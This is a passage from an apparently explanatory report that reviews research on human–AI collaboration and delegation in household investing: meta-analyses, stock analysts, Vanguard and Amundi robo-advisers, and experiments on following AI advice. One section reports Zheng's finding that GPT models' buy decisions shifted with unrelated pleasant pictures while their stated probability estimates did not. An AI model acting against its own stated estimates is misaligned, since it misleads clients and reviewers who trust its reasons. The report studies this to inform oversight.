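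These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because few of them used generative AI. In October 2026, the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that includes only generative AI and covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the team checked 30 papers at each stage. The pattern is much the same as before. People with AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35.

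The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably at least a year old. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses. The averages give a firm reason not to assume that a human reviewer improves the output, but they do not predict what would happen with its own advisers.

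Dividing the labour looks more promising. In 2024 only three experiments had given the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 data, experiments with some division of labour had better results against both standards, but they may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the division at random across studies. Still, the finding supports letting software calculate the drift while the adviser finds out about the family's plans, rather than having both do the whole job and then reconcile their answers.

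Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to the humans. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study lasted one session, with about 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little chance of learning when to distrust the AI.

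Studies without that feedback averaged −0.17 against the better of human or AI, and studies with it averaged +0.12, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. No study assigned feedback at random, and the +0.30 average comes from only 24 effect sizes, so the pattern is worth investigating but too tentative to rely on.

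The idea is hard to apply to investing. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and fund returns are both noisy and delayed. The firm could instead give feedback on mistakes it can check within days, such as missing a tax bill or choosing a fund that is worse than an available alternative in some way and better in none.

### Giving the AI the same weight every time

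People with good information can still combine it badly with an AI's predictions. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes participants had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The best response is to depart from the algorithm in those cases and follow it in the others. Participants instead tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights each time. This habit, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting, raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

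Suppose the software recommends that a household keep $10,000 in cash. In one case, the adviser would keep $25,000 because the family needs another $15,000 for a new roof, which the software has no record of. Splitting the difference gives $17,500, which leaves the family $7,500 short. In another case, there is no roof to pay for, and the adviser favors $20,000 only on a feeling. Splitting the difference gives $15,000, which is $5,000 more than the family needs to keep in cash. The weight on advice is 0.5 in both cases, but it should have been 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

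Two remedies reduced prediction error in later experiments. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut error by 25%. Steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm cut it by 34%. Under the second remedy, the adviser would start with the software's $10,000, check which facts it lacked and add $15,000 for the roof. The participants were predicting product demand, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to financial advice, but an adviser can adopt the method at almost no cost.

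Radiologists showed a similar weakness in a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between what they saw and what the AI saw. The researchers concluded that unless someone could correct these mistakes, it was best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both.

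Ignoring the overlap between what a person and an AI know is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model in which the benefit of AI assistance depends on how much it adds to what the human already knows. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. An adviser and a chatbot that have both read the same bullish report on a company may agree about its shares, but their agreement provides little more evidence than one opinion would.

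### Stock analysts and AI

Stock analysts are easier to study than household advisers because they publish hundreds of thousands of dated forecasts. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained a model to predict share prices 12 months ahead from company filings, industry trends and economic data, excluding analysts' forecasts. They then compared its predictions with those of analysts for the same companies from 2001 to 2018.

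The published version covers over 1.1 million price forecasts by 11,890 analysts. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* reports that the AI's forecast was more accurate than the analyst's 54.5% of the time. Analysts did better on small, thinly traded companies, on those whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents, and on those at risk of failing. The AI did better where there was a lot of public information to read. It had no advantage over the roughly 7% of analysts who had been in the top half every year for five years. Analysts beat the AI about 69% of the time at predicting companies' earnings rather than their share prices.

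Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. The combined model beat the AI-only version 54.8% of the time, according to Morningstar. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. Avoiding extreme errors may matter more to a client than the small gain in average accuracy, since one disastrous forecast can do more harm than many slightly bad ones.

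In the combined arrangement, the analysts made their forecasts as usual, without reading the AI's output, and a machine worked out how much weight to give them. The result therefore shows that the analysts knew things the AI did not. People often cite this research as evidence for human–AI teamwork, but it did not test whether the analysts could have made equally good use of the AI's forecasts. The radiologists and the product forecasters give some reason to doubt that they could.

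Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, come closer to answering this question. In December 2023 FactSet, a financial data company, added a language-model tool to its platform at no extra charge. Using a sample of 46,853 analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024, the researchers compared changes after that date in reports that cited FactSet with changes in other reports. Those citing FactSet came to use 26% more sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods of analysis. They also came out sooner after earnings announcements.

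But their forecasts became less accurate on average compared with other analysts'. The decline was mostly among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, had small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline. To check whether the information had got worse, the researchers gave the contents of the reports, along with company data and recent consensus forecasts, to a conventional machine-learning model. The model's accuracy did not fall, even in the cases where the busy analysts' accuracy did. Most likely, the tool produced more material, some of it conflicting, than a busy person could weigh up.

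The study's data show whose reports cited the platform, but not who used the tool. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the makeup of the group changed. Reports that cited rival data services showed no similar shift, so an industry-wide trend is a less likely cause. If the explanation is right, it also affects the override rule, which treats *q* as fixed, because an adviser with 80 recommendations to check in a morning will probably have a lower *q* than one with eight.

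### Recent tests of language models

A person can improve on a language model in at least some decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock a business should order. A conventional inventory algorithm always made the first suggestion, and then a person, a language model, or a language model followed by a person made the decision. Customer demand was the same in all three arrangements. The model and person together scored 0.534 on the study's measure of performance, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two arrangements. A difference that large was very unlikely to arise by chance.

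This result shows complementarity on the kind of task where the meta-analyses usually found a loss. It is less clear how far the finding applies to investing, because a shopkeeper who orders too much soon has a full storeroom, whereas a household with too much of its money in stocks may not find out for years.

How useful a reviewer can be also depends on how easy the AI's errors are to spot. Anyone who knows the target allocation can catch a chatbot's failure to rebalance with simple arithmetic, but other errors are much harder to see. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had several of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-4o to small versions of GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a safe bond and a stock that was either a good or a bad type. The models saw the stock's past payouts, from which Zheng could calculate the exact probability that it was good. Before each choice, they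 also saw a picture unrelated to the investment and described what it brought to mind.

The models chose the stock more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, but their estimates of the probability that it was good hardly changed. One model estimated that probability at 80% after an unpleasant picture, yet its choice did not follow from the estimate. The models would have earned significantly more by acting on their own estimates. Each step up Zheng's scale of pleasantness raised the chance of choosing the stock by about 2.4 percentage points in the older models and 0.3 points in the newer GPT-5.4 models. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may be even less susceptible.

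Pictures are only a convenient way to run the experiment. Zheng is concerned that chatbots now remember earlier conversations and saved preferences, so a household might get different advice about its 66% depending on whether it had last talked to the chatbot about a holiday or a funeral. Zheng also gave some models extra training on cheerful or gloomy restaurant reviews, then had them rate 176,889 financial news items from −1 to +1. The cheerful version averaged 0.41 and the gloomy one 0.18.

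A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a sensible-sounding reason would have trouble spotting this sort of error. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of these errors they would catch. But it does suggest asking the model for its probability estimate too, and checking that the recommendation follows from it. A firm could go further and take only the estimate from the model, then turn it into a trade using a fixed rule based on the client's target and limits.

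## Deciding whether clients should hand over the whole decision

A client who delegates fully still sets the goals and can leave, but gives up the final say on each trade. The example household's $12,000 sale would go ahead even if the household didn't want to sell stock that week.

That discipline is probably the main benefit, along with the time saved. But the household gives up control, gets less practice at making investment decisions, and loses a chance to notice when a trade doesn't suit it. If the partners had been asked to approve a $14,400 stock purchase just after one of them lost a job, they would at least have discussed it.

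Several experiments have tested how willingly people make this exchange. The investment algorithms in them were simple ones that predate today's language models.

### Algorithms compared with professionals

Holzmeister, Holmen and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, ran an online experiment with 408 Swedish finance professionals and 550 members of the Swedish public. Participants made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor, about $11, among two or five assets. They knew what each asset would pay if a coin landed heads or tails. The researchers then paid out the result of one randomly chosen decision.

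After making all 25 decisions, members of the public could replace them with an agent's. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three agents:

| Agent on offer | Agent's pay | Share of people who delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professional | Flat 200 kronor | 16.9% |
| Finance professional | Same payout as the client | 25.9% |
| Algorithm | None | 37.9% |

Giving the professional the same payout as the client raised delegation by 9 percentage points, and replacing that professional with an algorithm raised it by another 12 points. Clients who delegated were willing to pay about the same for each agent.

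Some of the algorithm's popularity may come from how the researchers described it. They told participants that it would maximise expected profit at their chosen level of risk. That is possible when a coin toss decides everything, but no bank can promise it for real investments. Participants also couldn't lose money, because they kept the original 100 kronor and received any returns on top. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that when people risked a loss, they became less willing to use an algorithm that had demonstrably outperformed a human expert.

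Other features of the design probably reduced delegation to all three agents. People learned only after they had done the work that they could delegate, so delegating saved them no effort. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 7% of the people invited from the general public completed the experiment.

The order was reversed when the researchers asked about real life. The 405 participants who said they invested at least occasionally rated how much they delegated on a scale from 0 to 10, averaging 3.4 for finance professionals and 1.7 for algorithms. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that few of them had ever been offered a robo-adviser, and that people may trust an algorithm built by researchers more than one built by a bank.

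### Trust, blame and unsuitable risk

Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation in the Swedish experiment. People whose trust in the type of agent on offer was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points more likely to delegate. The link appeared for both professionals and algorithms. But the researchers asked about trust after people had chosen, so some who delegated may have reported more trust to justify their choice.

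Trust may also help anxious people take risks. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny have argued that money managers work partly like doctors, giving nervous clients the confidence to invest. The Swedish results fit this idea. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who delegated rated the risk in their own decisions at 2.58 on average, but they asked the agent for 2.84. Delegating could help a family that keeps its retirement savings in cash out of fear, but a family that already holds as much stock as it can afford might end up with too much.

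Another motive for delegating is wanting someone else to blame if things go wrong. Holzmeister and colleagues measured this tendency with questions about everyday accidents, such as whether people who hurt themselves sometimes blame a bystander. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.5 percentage points more likely to delegate. The link was clearest for delegating to professionals on flat pay. It was almost as large for delegating to the algorithm, though that result could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that people find humans easier to blame.

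Having a manager to blame can make it easier for clients to sell losing investments. Investors often hold on to these because selling means admitting a mistake. Research by Tom Chang, David Solomon and Mark Westerfield, which Holzmeister and colleagues cite, found that this habit reversed when a manager had made the choice. But a client who always blames the manager may never ask whether the original goal was sensible.

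People who had made poorer decisions in the 25 tasks were more likely to delegate, especially to the algorithm. This is encouraging, because they had the most to gain.

Clients who delegated to a professional did not always get the risk they had asked for. In another version of the paper, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) compared the professionals' portfolios with the clients' requests. On average, the professionals took more risk for clients who wanted more. But about a quarter of the portfolios for clients who wanted no risk were riskier than the safest quarter of the portfolios for clients who asked for level 3.

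The algorithm applied the scale the same way every time. Suppose asset A pays 2.40 kronor per krona invested if the coin lands heads, and asset B pays 0.80 if it lands tails. At level 1, the algorithm puts 25% in A and 75% in B, which pays 0.60 either way. At levels 2, 3 and 4, it puts 50%, 75% and 100% in A. Such an algorithm avoids the professionals' inconsistency, but it can't detect whether a client has misunderstood the scale. A client who delegates everything might not discover a professional's inconsistency or their own misunderstanding until a bad year.

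### Reluctance to use a perfect robo-adviser

In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz and colleagues (2022) gave 160 students at a German university four small portfolio problems. For each, the students could choose the shares themselves or let a robo-adviser choose at no charge. The researchers told them that the robo-adviser used all the relevant information optimally.

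The payment was the portfolio's dividend divided by the variance of its dividends. In one problem, two shares each had an even chance of paying 8 units or nothing, independently of each other. Buying one of each gave the same expected dividend as buying two of the same share but half the variance, so the expected payment was twice as high. The robo-adviser always found the portfolio with the highest expected payment.

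Even so, the students delegated only 258 of their 640 decisions, or 40%. A third of the students never delegated, and their choices had an expected payment of €6.36, compared with €8.13 for those who always delegated. When students chose for themselves, they found the best portfolio 45% of the time if the shares moved independently, but only 28% of the time if the shares moved together and mixing them did not help.

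Half the students were choosing for another participant, who could ask them afterwards to justify the result. They delegated about as often as students playing for their own money, even though delegating gave them a chance to pass responsibility to the software. When they chose without the software, they found the best portfolio 41% of the time, compared with 30% for the other group. Having to answer to someone seems to have made them more careful.

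The 40% in Germany is close to the 38% of Swedes who delegated to an algorithm, yet researchers describe one result as aversion and the other as appreciation. The Swedish study compared the algorithm with professionals, while the German study compared it with the students' own judgement. Because the German experiment offered no human agent, it can't show whether students who turned down the algorithm distrusted software or wanted to decide for themselves, in which case they might also have turned down an equally good human.

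Other parts of the design may have encouraged students to do the work themselves. They saw ten years of past dividends, which looked useful for predicting the next one but were random. The session took about 15 minutes, and the expected cost of never delegating was less than €2. People might be more willing to hand over a decision that took up their free time and put their retirement savings at stake.

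In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) offered young adults a choice between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, with the participants' pay tied to the results. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference for either. After a mistake, they were no quicker to lose confidence in the algorithm than in the human manager.

This design made indifference more likely. Participants chose between two agents, so wanting to keep control gave them no reason to favour the human, and they could compare returns directly. They were slow to switch to the algorithm because they had trouble telling skill from luck. Suppose an algorithm earns one percentage point a year more than a human manager on average, but the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. If the gap follows a bell curve, the human will still earn more in about 42%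 of years.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments since 2020, likewise finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion. This gives firms a reason to ask why a client refuses to delegate. A client who dislikes software may accept a human manager, but one who wants to stay in control may refuse both.

### What happened to real portfolios

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied clients who had managed their own money at Vanguard and joined its Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017. In this hybrid service, a human adviser explained the plan, and trading became automatic once the client accepted it. The software checked each portfolio every quarter and traded if the holdings had moved too far from their target.

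The 55,202 clients in the main sample had a median of about $408,000 invested and an average age of 64. Their average portfolio changed considerably:

| | One month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Share of fund money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share of fund money in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly fund costs | 0.23% | 0.10% |

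For the roughly 38,000 clients with enough data, the average Sharpe ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382. Nearly all of the gain came from lower volatility, and expected returns fell slightly. When Rossi and Utkus compared each client's new portfolio with the old one, the average improvement was about 11%.

These figures probably overstate what clients gained. The researchers estimated expected returns from how each holding moved with a world stock index, a method that leaves out fees. In a rough calculation, deducting average fund costs and the service's 0.30% fee raises the ratio only from about 0.32 to 0.34. The service still looks worthwhile on average, but by a small margin.

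The clients who gained most had held little stock, a lot of cash, few index funds and few international investments. Sharpe ratios rose by almost 0.3 for those who had held no stock. The gain shrank quickly as the original stock share approached 10%, and it varied little among clients with more than 40%. A household that already holds 60% in broad stock funds should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than one with no stock.

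A higher Sharpe ratio does not always mean that a portfolio suits the client better. Cash has a ratio close to zero, so moving it into a diversified portfolio looks like a big improvement, but it could be a mistake for someone who needs the cash for a house deposit next year. The service also made clients' portfolios more alike. The middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% in stock before joining, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. Some of the extreme portfolios were surely mistakes, but others may have suited their owners.

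Clients spent an extra 90 minutes on the website in the month they joined, but eventually spent about 30 minutes a month less than before. Rossi and Utkus value the six hours saved each year at roughly $450. Clients kept checking their balances on their phones, which would show them a loss but not whether their target still suited them.

The study can't show what would happen to people who chose not to join. Only 31% of those who considered the service signed up, and the main sample leaves out anyone who quit within six months. Utkus also worked at Vanguard until 2020. However, the software chose the new portfolios, and most of the changes happened within two months, so clients probably would not have made the same changes at the same time on their own.

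Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied less wealthy investors after a large American robo-adviser lowered its minimum balance. More middle-class investors joined, but poor ones did not. Their model estimates a moderate gain for the middle class, and a gain about three times as large for middle-aged investors as for millennials. Because the robo-adviser changed the rule for everyone at once, this result depends less on who happened to want advice.

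### When delegation changes the other party's behaviour

A borrower may care who made the decision to lend, whereas the buyer of a household's index fund neither knows nor cares who decided to sell it. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, tested this with a modified trust game. In the usual version, one person decides whether to send money to another, who then decides whether to return some of it. In this version, the players were lenders and borrowers, and lenders could delegate the lending decision.

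Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger if an algorithm had made the decision. The players had the same financial incentives and could observe the same things in both cases. Borrowers explained that lenders who delegated did not seem to have put in much effort or to be very involved.

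A small drop in the repayment rate can cancel out the benefit of delegating. Suppose someone lends $1,000 for a year at 10% interest, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. If 95% of borrowers repay, the lender makes an average of $45 per loan. If delegation reduces that to 90%, the lender loses an average of $10, even if the algorithm chose borrowers as well as the lender would. These numbers are illustrative, and real lenders have contracts and courts that make it harder for borrowers to default.

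PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a similar loss of trust in experiments with more than 3,000 people. For investors, this effect matters most in private loans, family businesses and negotiated deals, where the other side's goodwill affects the return. It is little reason to avoid automatic trading in large public markets.

### When to delegate everything

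Full delegation makes most sense for a client who has settled on a goal but is unlikely to act on it, such as someone who has meant for years to invest a pile of cash or who sells whenever the market falls. Rossi and Utkus argue that automatic execution is crucial for advice to do any good, and leaving rebalancing to clients hurts those who put it off. A client who already owns cheap, diversified funds and rebalances on schedule has much less to gain.

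The example household can roughly estimate what it would gain by delegating. If it manages its own money and pays average fund costs, moving to a service like Vanguard's would save it about $260 a year in those costs. It would also save six hours a year, worth about $430 at $72 an hour, the wage Rossi and Utkus estimate for their median client. After the $600 advisory fee, it would be about $90 a year better off, before counting any benefit from better diversification or discipline. A 3% chance each year of an unnoticed misfit that costs $3,000 would wipe out that $90. The case for delegating therefore depends mostly on how badly the household would otherwise manage its portfolio.

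The manager or software also needs a clear rule that someone can check. The experimental algorithms solved problems with known odds, and Vanguard's software followed a target that the client had accepted. Telling a language-model agent to "invest my money in the best option" is not much like either case. People's willingness to use a provably optimal algorithm is therefore weak evidence that they should give an agent that much freedom.

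Finally, the client needs an easy way to report changes and to leave. A service could ask about jobs, health and large expenses once a year and before any unusually large purchase of stock. Clients should also find out in advance whether leaving would force them to sell funds and pay tax. With these protections, the household could reasonably delegate all its rebalancing and keep only the decision about the 60% target.

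## Giving advice while the client keeps the final say

A household that doesn't want to delegate its rebalancing can ask for advice instead. When stock reaches 66% of its portfolio, the software recommends selling $12,000 of stock, and the household decides what to do. Selling the full amount returns the portfolio to 60% stock, selling $6,000 brings it to 63%, and ignoring the message leaves it at 66%.

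The household can now stop a sale that no longer suits it, but it can also delay one it should make. How much harm those delays do depends on how often people act on advice. The most detailed evidence on this comes from French savers.

### Alerts in French savings plans

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies a robo-adviser that leaves every decision to the client. Amundi, a large French asset manager, introduced it in August 2017 for employee savings plans. Employees receive part of their pay each year as money to invest in funds their employer offers. They usually can't withdraw it for five years or, in some plans, until they retire. The average saver had about €35,000 invested, and the median was about €13,000.

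The robo-adviser asks about risk tolerance, financial knowledge, age and how long the money will stay invested, and then proposes a mix of funds. If the employee accepts, the software sets up the portfolio. Later, it sends an email if the portfolio has moved too far from its target. The rule is to send an alert if

|current share − target share| > threshold

for at least one type of fund, or if a measure of the whole portfolio's risk has moved too far. Amundi keeps the thresholds confidential. An employee who gets an alert can log in, look at the proposed trades and approve them without paying a trading fee. If the employee does nothing, the portfolio stays as it is.

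By November 2018, 14,635 employees at 770 firms had subscribed, and the software was advising on 18,164 of their accounts. The researchers followed these accounts from January 2016 to June 2021 and compared them mainly with the accounts of people who had started the service's questionnaire but declined to subscribe, using a random sample of 20,000.

The service made people pay more attention to their savings. Subscribers logged in about 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of about one. Part of that increase came from signing up, but logins were still 0.14 a month higher excluding the month of subscription. Subscribers also changed their portfolios more often. The software had proposed nearly all of the extra changes, and the number that people made on their own initiative stayed almost the same.

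*Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025), an interview about the research, compares the alerts to a fitness tracker that makes people notice their habits. The hope is that savers will learn to manage their money better. There is little sign of that so far, since subscribers mostly did what the software suggested, and the interview treats lasting improvement as an open question.

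### What the alerts changed

Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. Because Bianchi and Brière knew the rule, they could also work out when non-subscribers would have received one, using each non-subscriber's holdings at the time of the questionnaire as the target.

In months when market swings triggered an alert, the chance that a non-subscriber rebalanced rose by about 10 percentage points, probably because the swings were also in the news. The increase was almost 30 points larger among subscribers, who got the email. Between the month before an alert and the month after, non-subscribers' stock holdings moved about four percentage points further from the target, while subscribers' holdings moved slightly closer to it. The alerts therefore worked mostly by preventing further drift.

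The comparison is a little unfair to the non-subscribers, who never agreed to a target. Some of them may have had good reasons to let their stock holdings grow. But the comparison still shows that an email can get many people to make a trade they would otherwise have skipped, which is the main thing an advisory service has to achieve.

The effect on returns is less certain. After subscribing, people held three percentage points more in stock and earned about 2.6 points a year more than the comparison group, net of fund fees. That is a very large gain for such a small increase in risk. If stock earns five points a year more than other investments, holding three points more of it would add only 0.15 points to the yearly return.

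To isolate the effect of rebalancing, the researchers compared subscribers with 1,295 non-subscribers whose stock holdings were already within five points of the software's recommendation. Subscribers still earned 1.2 points a year more. The period included two sharp market falls, each followed fairly soon by a recovery. Buying stock after a fall pays best in those conditions, so a long slump might have reversed the result.

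When Bianchi and Brière assumed constant expected returns, the overall gain fell from 2.6 points to between 0.5 and 1. That range is a safer guide to the future, and a household that already rebalances regularly should expect less. Bianchi and Brière argue that luck doesn't explain the larger gain, because they get almost the same figure from a model of the returns each portfolio should have earned given its exposure to stock and bond markets. But that model uses those markets' actual returns, so it can't remove the effect of a favourable period.

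### The cost of leaving the choice to clients

Bianchi and Brière then simulated what subscribers would have earned if the software had automatically made its recommended changes right after every alert. This would have added only 0.054 percentage points a year according to the main analysis, or 0.025 according to the paper's introduction. On the example household's $200,000, that is $108 or $50 a year.

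Total returns from September 2017 to June 2021 show the same pattern:

| Group | Total return |
|---|---|
| Subscribers, if rebalancing had been automatic | 12.85% |
| Subscribers, as they actually behaved | 12.61% |
| Non-subscribers with similar starting portfolios | 7.03% |

On average, these savers got most of the benefit of the software's rebalancing while keeping the final say, but results varied widely between people. About one subscriber in 20 would have earned at least 2.9 percentage points more a year with automatic rebalancing, or $5,800 on the household's portfolio. Another one in 20 earned at least 1.3 points more, or $2,600, by not following the software exactly. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation.

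Returns are also an incomplete measure of how savers fare when they keep the final say, because people rebalance mainly to control risk. In a rising market, ignoring the alert looks like a success if only returns are compared, even though it leaves the saver exposed to a larger loss in a crash. The simulation shows that keeping the final say reduced these savers' returns only slightly, but it does not show how much unwanted risk they carried.

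### Ignoring advice when markets fall

Subscribers acted on about 48% of alerts in normal times, but only 22.5% during two market falls, from October to December 2018 and from February to March 2020. When they rebalanced, they followed the software's recommendation about 85% of the time, and this share was much the same in falling markets. Most of those who did not follow the recommendation did nothing, rather than switching to a plan of their own.

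After stocks fall 30%, the example household's plan requires it to move $14,400 from bonds into stocks. If the household behaves like the French savers, it has a less than one in four chance of acting on the alert.

Doing nothing would leave the household with 51% in stock. If the market then climbed back to its old level, the household would miss a gain of about $6,200. If stock fell by another 20% instead, it would avoid a loss of $2,880. Inaction can therefore turn out well, but it means that fear or inattention has replaced the household's own plan.

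One possible remedy is for the service to announce the trade, wait a week and then place the order unless the client objects. The household would keep the final say, and its tendency to do nothing would now let the trade go ahead. Bianchi and Brière did not test this arrangement. The danger is that a household that has just lost an income could miss the email and end up buying stock with money it might need. The arrangement is easier to defend if the household has enough cash outside the portfolio to live on for several months.

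### Who chose to subscribe

Only about 2% of the employees offered the service had subscribed by November 2018. People who sign up for investment advice may be about to pay more attention to their savings anyway, so some of the change after they subscribed might have happened without the software.

*Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021), an earlier version of the research, found that people were more likely to subscribe if the recommended portfolio was very different from the one they had, especially if it was riskier. This is encouraging because it suggests that software can win clients without telling them what they want to hear. But it also suggests that many subscribers were looking for a change.

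Comparing subscribers with non-subscribers who had shown interest deals with part of the problem. The two groups' behaviour had followed the same trend before the subscribers signed up. The researchers got similar results when they compared subscribers with people who had ignored the offer, and with people whose employers had never made it. None of these comparisons can show what the subscribers would have done without the service.

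The findings on alerts are more convincing than those on returns because they compare what people did around the date of an email. Someone might subscribe because they already plan to invest more carefully, but that plan is unlikely to take effect in exactly the months when the software sends alerts. The results still apply only to people who had agreed to receive the alerts. If an employer sent the same emails to everyone, the response would probably be weaker.

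Brière works for Amundi, which sold the service and supplied the data. The paper declares no material interest in the results, and outside reviewers have checked that its calculations can be reproduced.

### One-click approval at an Indian brokerage

Unlike the French savers, who could rebalance for free, clients of a large Indian brokerage paid more in fees if they traded more. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studies a tool that the brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool read a client's holdings, used Markowitz's method to calculate how much to invest in each share, and displayed the result. The client could then carry out all the trades with a single click.

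The benefits went mainly to clients who had owned very few shares (fewer than five, according to the 2018 working paper). D'Acunto and colleagues report in a summary of the results that the less diversified clients increased the number of shares they held by more than 80% and cut their portfolios' volatility by more than half. Their trades also performed better on average.

Clients who were already well diversified had little to gain, because each additional share reduces volatility by less than the one before. If every share has a volatility of 40% and any two shares have a correlation of 0.25, going from two shares to four reduces the portfolio's volatility from about 32% to 26%, while going from 20 to 40 reduces it only from 21.4% to 20.7%.

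But these clients used the tool often and traded more, so they paid much higher fees without earning better returns. Suppose the example household paid 0.5% on every trade. Selling $12,000 of stock and buying bonds with the money would cost $120. If the household did this every month, it would pay $1,440 a year in fees, even though its portfolio was already diversified.

Approving each trade did not protect these clients from trading too much, because every proposal could look reasonable on its own. A brokerage that earns fees from trading also has little reason to tell clients to stop. A household that wants to approve its own trades could ask for recommendations only when its portfolio is several points off target, as the French savers' service did. It could also ask for a yearly total of what the trades have cost.

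The tool did help clients of all kinds curb three common habits: holding on to losing shares while selling winners, chasing shares that had recently risen, and selling whichever shares had done best or worst. To check that the tool was the cause, the researchers compared clients who had answered a phone call from the brokerage with clients who had missed one. Answering a call depends less on a client's interest in investing than choosing to use a new tool does.

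### How far people move towards AI advice

Clients can also change a recommendation before acting on it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the advice people keep when they can change it. The experiment, run in spring 2024, involved 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their workplace pensions.

Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, from a guaranteed deposit to very risky funds. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. A computer simulated how the final portfolio would perform until they turned 60, and the result determined their bonus, which ranged from 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $22).

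The researchers gave the same product information and the same request to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio with 60% in high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended a conservative one with 20%. Each participant saw one of the two recommendations, chosen at random, and learned only that it came from an AI. Each model's answers also varied. The researchers asked each one 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o 16 times.

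To measure pass-through, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. If *C* and *A* stand for the two recommendations and *p* for a participant's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven percentages, then

position of p = ((A − C) · (p − C)) ÷ ((A − C) · (A − C))

The dot means multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding the results. A portfolio halfway between the two recommendations scores 0.5. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A portfolio entirely in the guaranteed product would score −0.44 because it is even more cautious than the conservative advice. The formula ignores changes unrelated to the difference between the two recommendations.

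Pass-through is the average final position of people who saw the aggressive advice minus that of people who saw the conservative advice, after adjusting for where they started. It would be 1 if everyone copied their recommendation and 0 if everyone ignored it.

The calculation is simpler with only stock and bonds. Suppose one group of households receives advice to hold 80% stock and a similar group receives advice to hold 40%. If the groups end up holding an average of 67.4% and 52.6% stock, their holdings differ by 14.8 points. The recommendations differed by 40 points, so pass-through is 14.8 ÷ 40, or 0.37.

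The result was the same in Korea, where pass-through was 37% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who revised moved towards the advice. They typically moved about halfway towards it, which matches the usual results for weight on advice.

The effect on risk was substantial:

| | Aggressive minus conservative advice | Resulting difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
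|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 | Not detectable |

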